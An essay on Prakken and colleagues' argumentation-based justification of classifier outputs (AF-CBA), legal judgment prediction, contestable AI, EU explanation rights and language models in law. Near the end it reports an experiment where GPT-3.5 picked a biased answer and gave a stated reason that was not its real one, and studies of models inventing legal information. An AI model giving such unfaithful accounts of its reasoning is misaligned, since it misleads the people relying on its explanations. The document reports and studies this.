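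To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would have to decide in advance what an explanation should achieve. Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and Cremers (2021), who ran a user evaluation of rule-based and example-based explanations, recommend starting with a theory of the expected effects, then choosing a use case, participants and measures to test it. For AF-CBA, an obvious measure is whether users reject more of a classifier's wrong predictions without rejecting more of its correct ones.

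### Explaining a black box or replacing it

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin objects to explaining black boxes when the stakes are high. An explaining system that predicted as well as the black box could replace it, while one that predicts worse may lead users away from correct predictions. Rudin concludes that developers should instead build models people can understand.

Prakken and Ratsma again reply to the first part that their method is not a second classifier, and to the second that the only way to find the right approach is to develop and test each one.

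Their own experiments partly support Rudin. On Churn, the best of the six classifiers was a logistic regression, which they count as a transparent "white box". On Mushroom, a decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions about the features, was right every time. A less transparent model won only on Admission, where a random forest, which combines many decision trees, scored 0.964 against 0.947 for a single tree. The case for explanation is stronger when a company keeps its model secret, because the people affected cannot replace it.

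AF-CBA might itself serve as an interpretable model. Peters, Bex and Prakken tested this in *An Exploration into A Fortiori Case-Based Argumentation as an Interpretable Classification Approach* (2026) by having the program search for a winning strategy for each of the two outcomes. They had to drop the empty reply, which would give both outcomes a winning strategy, and decide which features can compensate for which others.

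They took these preferences from another classifier, using SHAP, a method that scores how much each feature contributes to a model's predictions. In the "global" version, one set of features can compensate for another if its total score is more than three times as high. The "conditional" version first derives rules from the data, then compares the scores separately among the cases that satisfy each rule. If the program can justify both outcomes or neither, it chooses the more common one.

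The table gives accuracy and then the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), both averaged over five rounds of training and testing. The MCC is 1 for perfect predictions and around 0 for guessing. The terrorism data concern whether an attack was a suicide attack.

| Data set | Accuracy of always choosing the more common outcome | Decision tree | Random forest | AF-CBA, conditional | AF-CBA, global |
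|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admission | .92 | .89 / .28 | .92 / .27 | .92 / .46 | .93 / .51 |
| Churn | .73 | .73 / .31 | .79 / .44 | .77 / .36 | .76 / .27 |
| Terrorism | .95 | .98 / .80 | .98 / .82 | .95 / .38 | .95 / .20 |
| COMPAS | .66 | .64 / .18 | .66 / .22 | .67 / .15 | .66 / .07 |

AF-CBA's accuracy is close to that of its rivals, but except on Churn, it is hardly more accurate than always choosing the more common outcome. Its weakness is plain from its MCC on the terrorism data, where it missed much of what the other models found. Its lead on Admission is also fragile. On the fifth of the data that Peters and colleagues set aside for a final check, the decision tree scored .59 and the two versions of AF-CBA scored .43 and .46. Only 39 of the 500 applicants had been refused, so a few cases can change this result.

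The share of cases the fallback decided also varied widely. The conditional version justified exactly one outcome in 86% of Admission cases, 71% of Churn cases and 76% of terrorism cases, but in only 14% of COMPAS cases. It justified both outcomes for nearly all the other people in COMPAS.

AF-CBA did better on cases where it justified only one outcome. On those cases in the Churn data, its conditional version had an MCC of .50, against .48 for the random forest and .36 for the decision tree. On COMPAS the scores, in the same order, were .43, .36 and .25. On the terrorism data it still came last. The improvement is partly due to these cases being easier, since the other models' scores on Churn and COMPAS also rose. Peters and colleagues suggest using AF-CBA where it reaches a single answer and another classifier for the rest.

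*An application of case-based reasoning to decision-making in Dutch administrative law* (Nouwens, Borg and Prakken, 2024) tested case-based reasoning methods on real decisions about whether driving licence applicants are medically fit to drive. Peters and colleagues report that the case base had over 30,000 cases and that traditional case-based reasoning was the most accurate method. Traditional case-based reasoning and a hybrid that added a measure of similarity both did better than methods that relied only on whether precedents force an outcome.

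Lower accuracy might be acceptable if AF-CBA were much easier to understand. Peters and colleagues compared the size of its disputes with that of decision trees. On Churn, the conditional version's disputes had 2.4 branches on average, while the decision tree had 1,091 endpoints. The disputes were larger on COMPAS, averaging 72 branches against 1,993 endpoints for the tree, and one dispute had 1,093 branches.

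This comparison favours AF-CBA, because a decision tree covers every possible case, while a dispute covers only one. To see why a decision tree classified one customer as likely to leave, a person only has to follow a single path, which on Churn averages about 11 steps. Peters and colleagues also used default settings, which let the tree grow without a size limit.

The preferences are harder to understand than the disputes. A user can read that low weapon sophistication compensates for fewer casualties, but the reason is that another model relied more heavily on weapon sophistication. Peters and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves a black-box component in the system, which Rudin wanted to avoid. They also say it is unclear whether experts find precedents or decision trees more intuitive, and call for a systematic user study.

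## The claim that legal explanations should be arguments open to challenge

AF-CBA justifies a classifier's output but does not explain how the classifier reached it. Prakken and Ratsma acknowledge that the justification may have nothing in common with the way the classifier works.

Suppose a bank's classifier refuses a loan because of the applicant's postcode. An explanation in the strict sense would reveal this. Methods such as LIME, which estimates how much each feature contributed to an output, try to do so. A justification would give the bank grounds to defend the refusal, for example that it also refused an earlier applicant with smaller debts and a higher income. Both accounts could be true, and the applicant would probably most want to hear about the postcode.

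Prakken's reasons for his interest in justification come from law. He developed many of them with Floris Bex, a researcher at Utrecht and Tilburg who has also led an AI lab for the Dutch police.

### Why a prediction is not a legal argument

In 2016, researchers reported that a program could predict with 79% accuracy whether the European Court of Human Rights would find a violation, and some newspapers announced that computer judges were near. Bex and Prakken (2020), in *The legal prediction industry*, argued that such a program gives a judge no help in deciding a case. Their argument has three premises:

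1. Judges must justify their decisions on legal grounds.
2. A program trained to predict decisions finds statistical correlations between features of cases and their outcomes.
3. A correlation is not a legal ground.

In his 2024 inaugural address, Prakken said that "a statistical prediction is not a legal argument" and that programs meant to support judges or lawyers in individual cases should therefore produce arguments.

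Bex and Prakken give the example of a judge who considers it relevant that an accused person would lose their job if sent to prison. Unemployment correlates with where people live, so residence will help a program trained on past sentences to predict who goes to prison. But no judge could tell one offender that he must go to prison because he lives in the Bronx, and his accomplice that he gets a conditional sentence because he lives on Manhattan's Upper East Side.

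Some correlations make no legal sense. In a later program for the human rights court, the word combinations that best predicted a violation were "district prosecution office", "the district prosecutor" and "the first applicant". Its accuracy fell to between 58% and 68% when researchers trained it only on cases older than the ones it had to predict.

Many programs described as predicting legal judgments do not really predict them. In *What information does an algorithmic legal judgment prediction give?*, Prakken (2024) cited a survey by Medvedeva and McBride of 171 papers on predicting judgments. In 159 of them, the program needed the decision it was supposed to predict.

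### How far the argument reaches

The duty to give legal grounds binds courts, but it is weaker for the companies in some of Prakken and Ratsma's examples. A telephone company that wants to keep its customers mainly needs to know who is likely to leave. Bex and Prakken, in *Can Predictive Justice Improve the Predictability and Consistency of Judicial Decision-Making?* (2021), make a similar point about banks, which can rationally rely on statistics to limit their losses over many loans. But the individual applicant wants the bank to consider their particular circumstances.

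Giovanni Sartor asked Bex and Prakken whether a court could think like a bank, and whether judges should always follow a program if doing so would reduce their mistakes. They answer that this depends on the legal system's aim. If the aim is to minimize errors in the long run, they see no objection in principle. But they believe that most legal procedures aim at justice in the individual case, and that always following the program would probably break current procedural rules.

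This is a large concession, because it makes the case against prediction depend on what courts are for. A defendant might well prefer a court that is wrong less often to one that gives better reasons. However, as Bex and Prakken (2021) write in *On the relevance of algorithmic decision predictors for judicial decision making*, "Correctly predicting a decision is not the same as predicting a correct decision." Some past decisions were wrong, so comparing predictions with them cannot measure a court's errors.

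They contrast this with diagnosing skin cancer, where doctor and program perform the same task and a microscope can show which was right. So they accept that courts may use programs to estimate facts, such as the nitrogen emissions of a planned activity, if the judge knows enough about the program's quality.

The premise about correlations also does not cover programs that work from legally relevant factors, as HYPO and CATO did. Two studies of such programs reached accuracies of up to 88% and 92% on trade secrets cases. A program of this type can support its prediction with legal reasons, for example that the information gave the plaintiff a competitive advantage and that plaintiffs won earlier cases like this one. Bex and Prakken accept that this may be useful to a judge, but they think the judge should then consider only the reasons and ignore the program's accuracy. However, someone first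 has to identify the factors in each case, which is slow and already a form of legal interpretation. Prakken noted in 2024 that language models had become much better at extracting factors from texts.

### Predictions as a check on consistency

A judge might still consult a prediction to find out what colleagues would decide. In 2018, a Dutch judge expected that judges would soon have to explain why they departed from a prediction. Prakken replies with an analogy. If 98% of Italians eat pasta every week, that figure still does not apply to Claudia, an Italian who is allergic to pasta. Similarly, a program's being right in 85% of test cases does not mean that a plaintiff it predicts will win has an 85% chance of winning, because the judge knows much more about the case than the predicted outcome.

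Bex and Prakken also doubt that predictions would make judges more consistent in any useful sense. If every judge had to follow the same program, they would all agree, but the program's mistakes would tend to become law. If judges only consulted it, they could not learn from its prediction which past cases were similar. They might also feel pressure to accept the prediction and think less hard about the case.

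The pasta example is too weak to support Prakken's conclusion that predictions give judges no useful information. Most facts about an Italian have no bearing on pasta. A judge who has studied a case and finds that a usually reliable program predicts the opposite outcome has some reason to check for an oversight. Experiments are needed to find out whether judges would check or simply accept the prediction.

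Bex and Prakken call for experiments with real decision-makers, and Prakken points to some earlier ones. Tessec was a knowledge-based system that helped Dutch officials decide on social benefits. A 1991 study found errors in 34 of 50 cases before Tessec was introduced and in 18 of 50 afterwards. This is encouraging for knowledge-based support in general, but it does not show that disputes over precedents would help.

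### Whether AF-CBA meets its own standard

The residence example raises a problem for AF-CBA. If residence is a feature and a program sets the tendencies from correlations, as in the 2022 experiments, living in the Bronx becomes a point in favour of prison. The opponent may object that the accused has fewer convictions than the person in the precedent, and the proponent can reply that living in the Bronx makes up for this. The exchange looks like a legal argument but still rests on the correlation. Someone with legal knowledge therefore has to choose the features and check their tendencies.

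Bex and Prakken warn that "just showing similar cases is not yet a genuine legal explanation". AF-CBA goes further by giving a reason for following the precedent, but that reason is only as good as the tendencies and compensations it is based on.

A plausible justification can also hide an improper reason for a decision. Prajescu and Confalonieri (2025), in *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI*, recall the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority's risk model was twice as likely to flag people as possible fraudsters if they had dual nationality. A method like AF-CBA might have justified each flag by citing similar families, without mentioning nationality. A family could then have refuted the comparison without learning why the model had flagged them.

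Appeal courts examine the reasons that judges give, even though judges may also have hidden motives. Lawyers can hold a judge to those reasons in later cases, but a classifier is not bound by the assumptions that AF-CBA supplies for it. Finding discrimination requires testing the classifier itself.

### What a person could contest: a late benefit application

Prakken's inaugural address gives an example of an open legal question. Under one law, an agency must reject a late application for benefits unless the applicant had a reasonable excuse. The designers of a computer system decided that anyone up to seven days late had such an excuse and that nobody else did. Prakken objects that this choice ultimately belongs to judges, who often consider the circumstances.

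Suppose a judge has accepted an applicant's own illness as a reasonable excuse, and a new applicant is late because their child was ill. In AF-CBA's terms, the proponent of accepting the excuse cites the earlier ruling. The opponent points out that the new applicant was not ill. The proponent replies that the child's illness takes the place of the applicant's own. The agency or the applicant could challenge several parts of such a justification:

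| Assumption | Possible challenge |
|---|---|
| The earlier ruling is the right precedent | In another ruling, a judge rejected the excuse of someone who was caring for a sick relative |
| A longer delay always counts against the applicant | A long delay may show how serious the illness was |
| A child's illness makes up for the applicant's own good health | A healthy parent could still have filled in the form |

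In the 2022 model, the opponent can cite the ruling about the sick relative but has no move for the last two challenges in the table. Prakken observes that lawyers often settle such questions by weighing interests, here the applicant's health or family life against the agency's interest in processing applications efficiently. A program can include this step only if someone supplies the reasons.

### Where reasons for downplaying can come from

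Prakken and Ratsma suggest two sources, one of which is a factor hierarchy like CATO's. In such a hierarchy, two concrete factors can replace each other if they fall under the same broader concern. In the benefits example, both illnesses count as a medical emergency in the household, but only the applicant's own illness counts as being physically unable to apply. Whether one illness can replace the other therefore depends on which broader concern is chosen, and people can argue about that choice.

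The other source is the values that a decision promotes. In the trade-secrets dispute, the proponent could say that bribery outweighs reverse-engineering because honesty matters more than stimulating economic competition. A user who ranks these values differently can then see exactly where they disagree with the proponent.

In *Arguments Based on Domain Rules in Prediction Justifications* (2024), Peters, Bex and Prakken add rules from experts to the justification of a prediction. In their example, a classifier labels a violent incident as terrorism. The precedent had five casualties and a simple weapon, while the new incident has ten casualties and a sophisticated weapon. Many casualties suggest terrorism, but a sophisticated weapon is evidence against it and perhaps suggests a targeted assassination. The proponent of the terrorism label therefore has to show that the higher number of casualties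 compensates for the more sophisticated weapon.

An expert rule allows the compensation if there are at least four casualties. Another expert may add an exception for extremely sophisticated weapons, and a further rule may override that exception if there are at least 30 casualties. The program treats these rules as arguments that attack one another and uses Dung's grounded extension to determine which to accept. With ten casualties and an extremely sophisticated weapon, the exception applies and the compensation is not allowed. With 35 casualties and the same weapon, the compensation is allowed.

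Rules can also combine features, for example by adding the numbers of dead and wounded, or apply only to a certain time and place. They can even support the empty reply, by giving an expert's reason why a difference does not matter in a particular context. If every compensation needed such support, the proponent could no longer be sure of winning, and the user would learn more from a win.

The rules in the paper are illustrations, and Peters and colleagues leave usability studies to future work. Prakken and Ratsma had already proposed in 2022 that users might add their own knowledge and values during a dispute. They did not test this and said researchers should find out how realistic it is.

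### The programme of contestable AI

The explicit demand that AI systems be "contestable" comes from researchers other than Prakken. *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (Leofante, Ayoobi et al., 2024), co-written by Francesca Toni, one of the developers of AA-CBR, sets four requirements. The system must explain itself, the person contesting it must have grounds, the two must be able to interact, and the system must be able to correct whatever the person successfully contests.

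In their example, a bank lends only to people in continuous employment and counts any career break as an interruption. An applicant who took parental leave could contest the refusal or the rule that treats the leave as an interruption. A regulator could contest the bank's whole model. To contest the rule, the applicant needs a faithful explanation, one that reflects how the model reaches its decisions.

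AF-CBA would help this applicant contest the refusal but not the rule behind it, which AF-CBA does not reveal. They could cite a successful applicant and argue that parental leave should make no difference.

AF-CBA also has no step that corrects the classifier. This matters a great deal when a bank processes thousands of applications automatically, because the classifier will apply the same rule to the next parent, but it matters less in court, where the judge can decide otherwise. Leofante and colleagues do not have a finished alternative, though. They wrote a position paper, and they expect complete contestable systems to take considerable engineering work.

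### What EU law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. Where it allows them, people can generally ask for human intervention and contest the decision. They also have a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a 2025 case about a credit assessment, the EU's Court of Justice held that this right includes an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data. An AF-CBA justification would probably not meet this requirement on its own, since it does not show how the classifier used the data.

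Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to a clear and meaningful explanation when a decision based on a high-risk AI system seriously affects someone. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Precedents might help explain the main elements, but they would not show what role the system played.

Prajescu and Confalonieri gave 2 August 2027 as the starting date for Article 86, but the EU has since amended the AI Act's timetable. The amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (*The National Law Review*, July 2026).

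### Language models and a police system

In 2024, Prakken's main example of a legal argumentation system in use was an online tool that Bex's team had developed for the Dutch police. People who suspect that a web shop has cheated them describe what happened. The tool extracts the facts from their text, builds arguments for and against fraud, and advises them whether to file a complaint. For example, a product that never arrived supports a finding of fraud, while a well-known quality mark on the shop's site counts against it. The tool applies rules and does not justify a classifier's output, so its success is not evidence for AF-CBA.

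The police tool resembles the design Prakken recommended for language models that year. A knowledge-based core would do the legal reasoning, and a language model would be the conversational interface, translating between ordinary and formal language. He advised against using generative AI where it could have a high impact on personal, legal or societal interests until sound research had shown it was reliable enough.

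Prakken cited studies in which GPT-3.5 invented legal information in 69% of its answers and GPT-4 in 43%. Commercial tools that combined a language model with a search engine did so in 17% to 33% of theirs. Much stronger models have since replaced these, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones. Prakken thought that purely generative systems might one day be reliable enough, and that formal models of argument could then help people write prompts and check the results.

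Prakken also cited an experiment in which GPT-3.5 saw a series of questions whose correct answer was always A. It then tended to choose A even when B was correct, and gave a reason that had nothing to do with this pattern. Prakken found it disturbing that the stated reason was not the real one. The reasons AF-CBA gives are also not the real ones, by design, although a user can check each cited case.

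In his December 2024 talk, Prakken still held that predictions do not help judges, but said they might help people estimate their chances in court if the relevant features are stable, there is enough data and the system can engage in dialogue. He also wanted researchers to test whether systems are useful, not only how well they perform.

Later work supports Prakken's caution about performance figures. In *Predicting the Court*, Stillwell and Harrington (2026) tested four language models from 2025 on every case argued on its merits in the US Supreme Court's October 2025 term. The models predicted some aspects of the decisions surprisingly well, but the usual measures overstated their performance.

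Language models also change the argument of 2020, because a model that writes a legal argument gives the judge more than a correlation, even though it learned to write from statistics. The judge can assess that argument on its merits, as Bex and Prakken recommend for a law journal. The argument may still be bad, and *Trustworthy Legal Reasoning in 2026* (2026) warns that a plausible answer can rest on outdated law or the wrong jurisdiction. In *Can Doctrine Harness Silicon Law Clerks?*, Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kruse (2026) doubt that a human judge can do much to stop an AI assistant from introducing ideological bias, or the parties from manipulating it.

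*Persuadability and LLMs as Legal Decision Tools* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) examines a requirement close to Prakken's, that a legal decision-maker must respond to both parties' arguments. People have no real chance to contest a model's answer if it never changes, but if it changes too easily, whoever has the better lawyer gains an advantage.
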